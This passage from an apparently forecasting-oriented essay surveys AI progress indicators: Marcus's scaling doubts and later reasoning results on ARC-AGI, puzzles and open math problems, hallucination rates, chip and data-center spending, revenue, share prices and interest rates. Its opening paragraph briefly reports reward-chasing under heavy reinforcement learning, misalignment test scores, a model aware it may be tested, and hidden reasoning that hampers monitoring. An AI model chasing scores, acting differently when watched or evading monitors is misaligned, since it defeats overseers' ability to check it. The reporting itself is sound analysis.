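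Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated tests, misaligned behavior fell as base models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this preliminary evidence, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be in a test. Better pretraining carries a risk too, since OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

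Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up research. Any voluntary limits would make the next plateau harder for forecasters to interpret. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. If more companies do this, loss may level off because developers chose to wait.

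## Predictions that neural networks could not reason

Loss curves cannot settle an older argument about whether a network trained to predict text can reason at all. Gary Marcus made the best-known case for doubt in his Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022).

### What Marcus argued in 2022

Marcus's essay began with a 2016 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who thought it obvious that the technique would outperform radiologists within five years. By 2022 it had not replaced any radiologists. Marcus attributed this to deep learning's reliance on pattern recognition, which is good enough for tagging photos but not for work where one error can kill someone. He wrote that it was least reliable in situations unlike its training data. For example, a Tesla had failed to recognize a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of a road. When Marcus and the computer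 scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story in which someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, its continuation had the person drink the mixture and die.

Marcus doubted that word prediction was comprehension and that scaling laws would last. He also thought the field might already be near diminishing returns. He cited DeepMind models larger than GPT-3, which had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and Google's finding that its larger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy.

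Marcus's remedy was to bring back symbols, which are codes that stand for things and that a program handles by general rules. The rule x = y + 2 works for any y, even one nobody has tried, but a network that has only seen examples may go wrong on an unfamiliar number. In a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map every time, a purely symbolic program beat the best neural entries by 3 to 1. Marcus wanted to keep neural networks and combine them with symbols. He counted DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as such a hybrid because it combined neural networks with a symbolic search through possible moves.

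The Nautilus essay did not predict that progress would stop or that AI would never reason, and it gave no date or test score. It ended with some optimism about hybrids. Many people knew only the title. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental*, Marcus wrote that he would soften the title slightly to make clear that progress in some directions doesn't mean progress in all. He also graded the essay's claims one by one and marked most of them "still true". Few of the claims could have been proved wrong, because phrases like "a long way from" have no threshold. One bolder claim was that deep learning would turn out to be only a tiny part of what trustworthy AI needs.

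### Tasks that got worse with size

Marcus had pointed to abilities that improved too slowly. Later in 2022, the Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. The organizers, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), report in *Inverse Scaling* that 11 tasks won third prizes and none met the standard for a higher one.

One winning task asked models to finish a famous quotation with a different last word. Larger models had memorized the original better and were more likely to write it instead. Another task, Hindsight Neglect, asked whether a bet had been wise. In the worked examples, every wise bet won and every foolish one lost, so a model could judge the bets correctly from the result alone. The test question described a bet whose result was misleading, such as a foolish bet that happened to win, and larger models judged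 it by its result more often.

The declines found in the contest were real, but most didn't persist in later models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, tested a Google model trained with five times as much compute as any in the contest. Scores still fell with size on four of the 11 tasks, but on six they fell and then rose, and on one they rose throughout. The researchers suggested that each task contains an easier, distracting task, and that small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the distracting one, and large models can ignore it. GPT-4 later got every Hindsight Neglect question right.

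### The ARC-AGI tests

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, designed a test called ARC-AGI to measure reasoning instead of memory. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old puzzles helps little. GPT-4o solved about 5% of the puzzles in 2024. That December, an early version of o3 solved 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power.

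Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, released a harder version in 2025, and the best entry in that year's contest scored 24.03%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% this year and that the winner reached 91.25%. The winning team says in its announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), that its system used open-source AI and had no internet access.

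ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games with no instructions, so the player must discover both the rules and the goal. Its results depend heavily on the software around the model. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes, while a "provider adapter" also preserves its reasoning.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
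| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

In July, no leading model on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard had got past the first level of one game. Judging by the leaderboard alone, language models seemed unable to learn new games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of that game once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. Much of the apparent difficulty came from how the models were tested. The rest has been shrinking too, as Fable 5.2's score in the standard setup shows.

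ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is close to the ability to act sensibly in a world the player has never seen, which Marcus had found AI lacked in NetHack. ARC Prize is preparing a fourth version of the benchmark for early 2027, to test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

### Apple's puzzles

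In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple challenged reasoning models more directly in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested the models on four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, rearranging blocks and ferrying pairs of people across a river.

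"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on puzzles, using a program to check every move. The ordinary versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. Both failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. Close to that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Gary Marcus covered the paper under the headline "A knockout blow for LLMs?"

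Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. The reply pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the Apple team had counted these cases as failures. It also argued that long answers hit the output limit, and that models could solve a 15-disk tower if allowed to write a program that produced the moves.

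The objection about the river puzzle is correct, but the output limit explains only some of the failures. The models were already failing at ten disks, where a solution takes about 10,000 tokens at roughly ten tokens per move, and the limit was 64,000. Solutions don't exceed that limit until 13 disks, which require 8,191 moves.

Small errors can explain much of that. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will finish a Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) 97% of the time and one with ten disks (1,023 moves) 36% of the time, and it will practically never finish one with 15. So a sudden collapse doesn't show that reasoning stops working at some level of difficulty. But small errors can't explain why the models wrote less, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could manage those 31 moves but not the 11 needed to take three pairs across the river. The Apple team suspected that the river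 puzzle was rarer in the training data, which would support Marcus's point about unfamiliar situations.

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they describe making several separate calls to a language model for each move and choosing the move by vote. Individual calls could still make mistakes, but the voting removed them. The limit that the Apple team found applied to a model writing one long answer, and other researchers had bypassed it within half a year.

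### The mathematics of 2026

Open problems have no known solution to memorize, so they test reasoning better than puzzles or International Mathematical Olympiad problems do. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the Olympiad results of July 2025 persuaded mathematicians who had dismissed AI as error-prone to try it, but did not show that AI could do research.

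On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open math problems, including 90 of the top 500 on one ranking. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), one unreleased model found the solutions, mostly from a single prompt and with an average of about three hours of computing each. One result was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) had considered "complete science fiction". Another mathematician, Roman Sauer, recognized one of his own favorite techniques in the solutions to two unrelated problems and called the solutions deeply creative.

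Success on 372 problems is less informative without the number of attempts. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports 4,000 attempts, a success rate of about 9%, and OpenAI has not disclosed which problems the model failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, avoided this difficulty by choosing 68 open problems in advance, for interest and difficulty, and giving every model the same budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, the best public model, solved only two of them (3%) within that budget, although solving any would have been astonishing a few years ago.

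djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, dealt with selection differently, by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for one year was four. djbinder also checked the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which might take more searching than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

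### Marcus's reply

Marcus has never accepted that results like these refute him. Early in 2025 he argued that reasoning models vindicated the essay, because developers had needed a new technique. For example, he counted DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 as a step towards hybrids because it learned partly from a system of rules that checked its answers. He conceded that he had not foreseen how well OpenAI's research assistant, Deep Research, would work. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he made the same argument about the coding progress of 2026, which he thought probably came more from code interpreters, verification and the software around the models than from scaling.

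He is right that larger pretraining runs alone did not produce the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025. Some research also directly supports hybrids. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program that used no neural network and solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combining it with the neural program that had won the 2025 contest raised the score to 31.53%, higher than either program scored alone.

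But "symbolic tools" can mean several different things. In R1, the rules only graded answers during training, and a neural network does the reasoning when R1 solves a problem. If grading by rules is enough to make a system a hybrid, then almost any network that learns from right and wrong answers is a hybrid, and the claim that deep learning needs symbols is almost impossible to disprove.

A better test is whether models can reason without symbolic tools while they work. In 2024, DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the Olympiad with systems built around a formal proof checker. A year later, OpenAI's model reached gold standard by writing ordinary prose, without tools. Some of the 2026 research results did not depend on a checker either. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, describes ten results that the model found before putting them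 into Lean, a proof-checking language. Only 127 of the 372 solutions in October came with a machine-checked proof.

The adapter in ARC-AGI-3 is software around the model, as Marcus would expect, but it contains no knowledge of the games and only lets the model retain its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning. Marcus was therefore right that such problems call for something like symbols. Surprisingly, a neural network learned to produce them, which is close to what he had criticized deep learning's supporters for hoping would happen.

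Scale probably also mattered, since OpenAI's groundbreaking mathematics began only after its pretraining loss started to fall again. But a few narrow abilities need very little scale. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a 75-million-parameter network trained only on such puzzles solved about 76% of the original ARC set. It solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2.

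In 2025 Marcus also doubted that the method behind reasoning models would carry over to the open-ended real world. He noticed that companies were demonstrating the models mainly on mathematics and code, where a program can generate huge numbers of checked examples. The models' mathematical results in 2026, though impressive, are therefore no evidence against his doubt. Their results on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence against it, since its games are new to the models, but these games also have fixed rules and a definite way to win.

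### How often models guess

Marcus's claim about reliability has held up better than his doubts about reasoning. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, asks models factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. In November 2026, the firm put GPT-6.2 Astra's rate at 59% (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). A few weeks earlier, it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*).

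These rates count wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not of all questions. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first, with a rate of 59%, gives about 24 wrong answers and declines to answer 16 times, while the second, with a rate of 4%, gives about two wrong answers and declines 38 times. A user who can't check the answers is much better off with the second model.

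The wide range suggests that neural networks can avoid guessing, as Gemini 4 Argon does. Developers can apparently train a model to recognize when it lacks an answer, but some of the strongest models still guess about half the time or more. The ability to solve hard problems has also turned out to be quite separate from the habit of admitting ignorance, though Marcus's essay treated failures at both as symptoms of the same weakness.

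Outside checks still matter for the same reason. Grossman (2026) notes in *Mathslopapocalypse* that within a day of releasing 722 papers in October, OpenAI retracted three and revised 14 more. None of the three retracted papers had a Lean proof. The retraction rate is low, but it reflects only what people found in one day, and some of the papers are more than 100 pages long.

### "Scaling alone will not do it" and "AI will not do it soon"

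Marcus argued that scaling alone would not lead to general intelligence. If scaling means only larger pretraining runs, the best verdict is "real but bypassed", because the systems that now lead on these tests also use reinforcement learning and long written reasoning. But reinforcement learning also takes enormous amounts of computing power, and someone who counts that as scaling could say that scaling succeeded. Either way, Marcus was more accurate about the problem than about the solution, since developers mostly added more deep learning.

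Many readers took the essay to mean that AI would not reason well any time soon. Marcus gave no date, so the claim can't be checked against a deadline, but as a prediction it was false from the start. Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis four years and eight months after the essay appeared.

People with no stake in Marcus's argument were also far too cautious. Thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that one week before the proof arrived, forecasters still expected it in 2035. Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity* recalls that in October the mathematician Terence Tao thought AI would probably need until 2050. Tao had been nearly right about how broad AI's progress would be. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, he predicted that within a few years AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures, including a few famous ones.

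Nothing has refuted the essay's doubts about everyday intelligence. Marcus wrote that AI was nowhere near a household robot that could understand a wide variety of requests and carry them out safely, and results in mathematics and puzzle games don't test that claim.

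## Chips, data centers, revenue and share prices as indicators

Forecasters who expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035 were probably judging by the models they could already use. Signs of the next models appear much earlier than the models themselves, because developers have to pay for chips, electricity and buildings before they can train anything. Outsiders can see much of the construction, though almost none of the training.

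### From a spending plan to a product

| Step | What outsiders can see | How often | Typical time the step takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending commitment | Companies' capital-spending plans | Quarterly | Months |
| Chip orders and power contracts | Chipmakers' results, permit applications | Monthly or quarterly | Overlaps with construction |
| Data center | Satellite images, Epoch AI's datasets | Irregularly | About two years for a gigawatt site |
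| Training run | Almost nothing | | Three to four months for a large run |
| Release | The developer's announcement | Every few months | One to four months or more after training |
| Revenue | Company reports and leaks | Quarterly at best | Begins at release |

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle report their capital spending every quarter and usually tell investors roughly what they will spend next. Their plans matter because these five companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. For 2026, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* lists planned spending of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Those four plans total up to about $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion that Tom's Hardware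 reports for the same companies in 2025.

Some published totals are much larger. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) uses Bloomberg's count of the five companies' future obligations, which includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. A 30-year lease at $1 billion a year adds $30 billion to such a total but only $1 billion to this year's spending.

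Chipmakers' results show how much of the money has been spent on hardware. Nvidia reports quarterly, and its latest revenue was $115.8 billion, double that of a year before, with about 93% coming from data centers (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*). TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's processors, publishes its sales every month. This is the most frequent measure available, but it includes chips for phones and other products as well as AI chips.

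Nvidia's results also exclude TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65% in three months, but their total computing power doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s, because the newer chips are faster.

Epoch AI's database of chip sales converts the main companies' chips into H100 equivalents. The world total was above 15 million when the group published the database in January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Broadcom's shipments in one quarter therefore equaled about an eighth of that total. The database relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates, so it can't be more precise than they are.

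Data centers are harder to hide because developers need permits and satellite images show the roofs, cooling equipment and electrical substations. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses both kinds of evidence to track 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. A gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years to build. One such site, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s in mid-2026. Its capital cost was $35 billion, or about $50,000 per H100 equivalent.

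Outsiders then get no further evidence until the developer announces a model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended between July and October 2026. Companies sometimes hold back a finished model for longer. Dario Amodei has said Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

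The delays add up to roughly two and a half years from breaking ground to a product, so a gigawatt site started in December 2026 should affect the models of mid-2029. New chips can arrive sooner if a building is ready for them, but a new generation also takes time to spread. Nvidia has announced a large system for 2027, but Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, expects only a fraction of the eventual installations to be complete in 2028 and most to follow in 2029.

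### Current growth rates

All the rates below are Epoch AI's. Where it gives a doubling time, the table converts it to yearly growth.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold |
| Cost of frontier training runs | 3.5-fold |
| Computing power of the largest data center (doubles every 7 months) | 3.3-fold |
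| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold |
| Power capacity of the largest data center (doubles every 10 months) | 2.3-fold |
| Computing power per dollar of AI chips | 1.49-fold |

Some of these indicators can be checked against each other. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much, spending on chips must be growing about 1.7-fold a year, after inflation. The four companies' capital spending is growing at a similar rate, 1.8-fold this year. The largest site's computing power grows faster than its electricity use, so its computing power per watt must be rising about 43% a year.

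The 2.5-fold growth in chip sales is much slower than the roughly sixfold growth in 2023. That surge came after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so public attention can also come before spending. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips, Rubin, which still had no recorded sales in the quarter that ended in July.

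The fivefold rate for training compute, an average since 2020, is the most doubtful. If the trend had continued from Grok 4 in July 2025, someone would by now have trained a model with about ten times as much compute, but public data don't show that anyone has.

### Dating a training run from a building site

OpenAI uses a data center in Abilene, Texas, that belongs to Oracle. A dataset from Epoch AI gives the site's capacity on several dates. The last column of the table assumes that a training run lasts 100 days and uses the whole site at 40% of its theoretical speed.

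| Date | Capacity (H100 equivalents) | Largest 100-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| June 28, 2025 | 0 | |
| September 26, 2025 | 130,000 | 4.5 × 10^26 |
| December 24, 2025 | 250,000 | 8.6 × 10^26 |
| May 23, 2026 | 510,000 | 1.8 × 10^27 |
| November 1, 2026 (projected) | 1,000,000 | 3.5 × 10^27 |

Suppose the November projection was right and the engineers need a month to get the new chips working together. A run could then start on about December 1 and end around March 11, 2027. If reinforcement learning and safety tests took another two to four months, OpenAI would release the model between mid-May and mid-July. If OpenAI used half the site for the run and the rest for experiments and serving users, the run would take 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, about 3.5 times as much as Grok 4. Epoch AI's fourfold trend from 2024 gives about 1.9 × 10^27 for the same month.

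The same method can be tested on a past case. Starting from December 24, 2025, it predicts a run from late January to early May 2026 and a release between early July and early September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, near the end of that window. This is weak support for the method, because OpenAI hasn't said where it trained Astra, and it releases models so often that any two-month window would probably contain one.

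The forecast could also be wrong if the last buildings are late, or if OpenAI starts on the half of the site that already works. OpenAI also uses Microsoft's large sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, and could train there or across several sites. The construction dates are therefore better evidence of how large a run could be than of when it will start.

Construction plans can also give early warning of a slowdown. If a site takes two years to build, one that will open at the start of 2028 should already be visible. The largest in Epoch AI's list for that date is Meta's Hyperion, with a planned 3.7 million H100 equivalents. If the record for a single site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 5.2 million by then. The known plans are only three or four months behind that trend, and Epoch AI may have missed a site. If nobody has found a larger one by the middle of 2027, a slowdown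 in the growth of single sites will be much more likely.

### Why more chips need not mean faster progress

Someone who tracked only chips and data centers would not have predicted Anthropic's faster progress. Scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that the faster progress was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that was most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

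METR's finding is compatible with compute still mattering. If Anthropic increased its training compute at the same rate before and after October 2025, that growth would have contributed to progress in both periods, but it couldn't explain why the second period was faster.

Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is a problem for forecasters who track data centers. Abilene could have completed a run of that size in 12 days with the chips it had in December 2025, and Colossus 2, the largest known site, could now do it in about two days, so the size of the largest data center clearly did not limit these models. ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports McCandlish's view that compute tracks the frontier of capability less well than outsiders expect, because much of the recent improvement came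 from better algorithms. He thinks progress could speed up further without much larger runs as AI does more of the research on algorithms. He also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the figure may not be typical.

OpenAI, by contrast, credited the sharp fall in its pretraining loss in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute. A year earlier, in October 2025, Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, despite many headlines that scaling was dead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that they based this on the hardware. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have tied up around half of them for three months. He thought that would have been "pretty irresponsible" when the company also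 had users to serve. The absence of a larger model was therefore evidence of a chip shortage, and more chips were already on order.

A company that buys a lot of chips may use few of them for its largest training runs. At the rough cost per FLOP implied by Grok 4, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $100 million. Anthropic spent nearly a hundred times as much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The rest of that money goes to serving customers, experiments, reinforcement learning and other training. Transformer cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute served users.

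Most of the world's AI chips are outside frontier developers' training programs. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Record-size sites are often shared, too. Colossus 2 serves Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as well as its owner. A rise in capital spending may therefore mean that more people are using existing models, or that companies have built more than they need. How busy the chips are distinguishes these two cases. Anthropic's tighter limits at peak hours in 2026 were a sign of heavy use, while Nvidia equipment counted as sold sat unused in Amazon's warehouses, waiting for electricity.

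Developers can also deliberately leave finished capacity unused for training. Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. Outsiders had an early sign of the delay, although Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company could have seen either date. Anthropic's filing for its share sale, dated October 26, listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors, five weeks before Amodei's announcement made headlines. The filing is a better source than a blog post about the same decision because false statements in it carry legal penalties.

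### Revenue as a measure of use

Unlike benchmarks, revenue shows whether people find a model useful enough to pay for. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an eightfold annual rate. A full year at that rate would take the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI from $30.4 billion at the end of 2025 to about $240 billion.

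This apparent acceleration may not be real. Todd points out that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it. Suppose a company with 90% of the revenue grows 3.5-fold every year and a company with 10% grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it makes up most of the total, in which case the acceleration would be real.

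Annualized revenue is usually the latest month's revenue times 12. It is a good measure of current use, but for a company growing steadily at eightfold a year, it is about 2.2 times the revenue the company received over the past 12 months. Comparing one company's annualized figure with another's yearly accounts would therefore be badly misleading.

Revenue tends to understate how useful AI is, because competition from free open-weight models holds prices down. It also stops tracking demand when developers run out of chips, since a company that can't serve more customers can earn more only by raising prices. Revenue then follows the opening of data centers, so the two are no longer independent evidence. Revenue also pays for more compute, so it contributes to later models as well as resulting from earlier ones.

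The data should improve. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, so the company will have to publish quarterly accounts. Outsiders still depend on announcements and leaks for OpenAI's figures.

### The sell-off of fall 2026

Share prices are forecasts by investors, who lose money when they are wrong. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). The Nasdaq dropped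 again on December 4, to 24,187.

None of the reported worries was that models had stopped improving. METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed on the day of the November crash, and twelve days later Nvidia reported that its revenue had doubled. Share prices can fall while models improve and revenue grows, because shareholders care about future profits, and capable models don't guarantee profits to the companies that pay for them. Competition can pass the benefits on to customers, or a law can stop a company from building.

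A rise of one percentage point in the return investors require is enough to make share prices fall as far as chip shares did, even if nobody changes their forecast of AI or of profits. If a company's payments to shareholders start at D and grow at a rate g forever, and investors require a return of r, the shares are worth D/(r − g). With g at 5%, raising r from 8% to 9% lowers their value from about 33 times D to 25 times D, a fall of a quarter.

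Explaining any single share-price movement is also risky. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on November 30, the day Amodei announced the delay to pretraining. But as Tech Trenches points out, MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced many funds to buy them. The rise is therefore not clear evidence that investors approved of caution.

The sell-off is better evidence about the start of the chain, because data centers depend more and more on outside money. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would pass the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or run down their savings, and low share prices and nervous lenders make all of this harder. So far there is evidence of worry but not of spending cuts. If the sell-off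 leads the companies to cut their plans for 2027, the effect on frontier models would come mainly around 2029.

### What interest rates say about transformative AI

*AGI and the EMH* (Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, 2023) argued that interest rates are a better guide than share prices to whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what investors know.) People who expect to be either much richer or dead in 20 years have less reason to save now and more reason to spend or borrow. If many investors thought this way, lenders could demand higher real (after-inflation) interest rates. Share prices are harder to interpret because faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates reduce what those profits are worth today.

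Economists write the relation as

r = ρ + h + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, h is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With ρ = 1%, no risk of extinction, γ = 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. Growth of 10% would raise it to 11%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would add five points with no extra growth at all, so the argument covers disasters as well as booms.

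When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote, the US government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate below 2%. They concluded from this that markets did not expect transformative AI within those 30 years. Anyone can repeat the test, because the US Treasury publishes the yields on its inflation-protected bonds every working day.

However, the test is much better at detecting that investors are confident in transformative AI than that they give it a modest probability. Suppose transformative AI would mean ten more years of 2% growth followed by 20 years of 20% growth. With the same settings as above, investors who were certain of this would demand a real rate of 15% on a 30-year bond. The table shows the rate they would demand if they were uncertain.

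| Investors' probability of transformative AI | Real rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
| 90% | 9.9% |
| 100% | 15.0% |

The rate barely moves when the chance of transformative AI is low because a bond is worth most to its owner if AI does not make everyone rich, and that outcome largely determines the bond's price. A 10% chance adds only about a third of a percentage point, which changes in government borrowing or monetary policy could easily hide. Low rates in 2023 were therefore good evidence that investors did not think transformative AI was likely, but weak evidence that they had ruled it out.

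Investors may also have been wrong, as many forecasters were. In principle, someone who saw AI coming could profit by borrowing at low long-term rates, and the bet would pay off once other investors changed their minds, even before AI arrived. But other investors could take years to change their minds, and few funds can hold a losing position that long.

The formula also treats everyone as one average person. If the gains went to a few owners of AI companies while most workers feared for their jobs, many people would save more, which would push rates down. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) found that long-term US bond yields tended to fall around major model releases in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. Under the formula, this means the releases led investors to expect less growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. There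 were only a few releases, and other news arrived in the same weeks, but the result fits poorly with the view that each new model is a step towards explosive economic growth.

A rise in interest rates would also be hard to interpret. Investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share. Companies that borrow for construction on this scale compete with other borrowers, which can raise rates even if every lender expects ordinary growth. Timing might help distinguish the two causes, because borrowing for construction should mostly affect rates over the next few years, while an expected transformation in the late 2030s should mostly affect the rates that bond prices imply for that decade.

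## Benchmark trends and task time horizons as indicators

Benchmarks measure AI models directly, whereas bond yields and share prices reflect what investors expect of AI. Anyone can look up benchmark results, but most benchmarks stay useful for only a year or two, so a forecaster who wants a longer trend has to link several of them.

### Why a single benchmark misleads

If the best models improved by the same amount every year, their scores on a typical benchmark over five years might be 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99%. Someone watching only this test would see almost nothing happen, then a leap, then a stall, even though the models improved at a steady pace. The stall can come earlier if the answer key contains mistakes. With 5% of the answers wrong, a perfect model would score about 95%.

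Progress on one benchmark is also of little help in predicting progress on the next. Second Thoughts gives the example of someone in 2013 looking at a chart of speech recognition scores. They might have predicted the 2015 scores, but they could not have known that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. By 2018, language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

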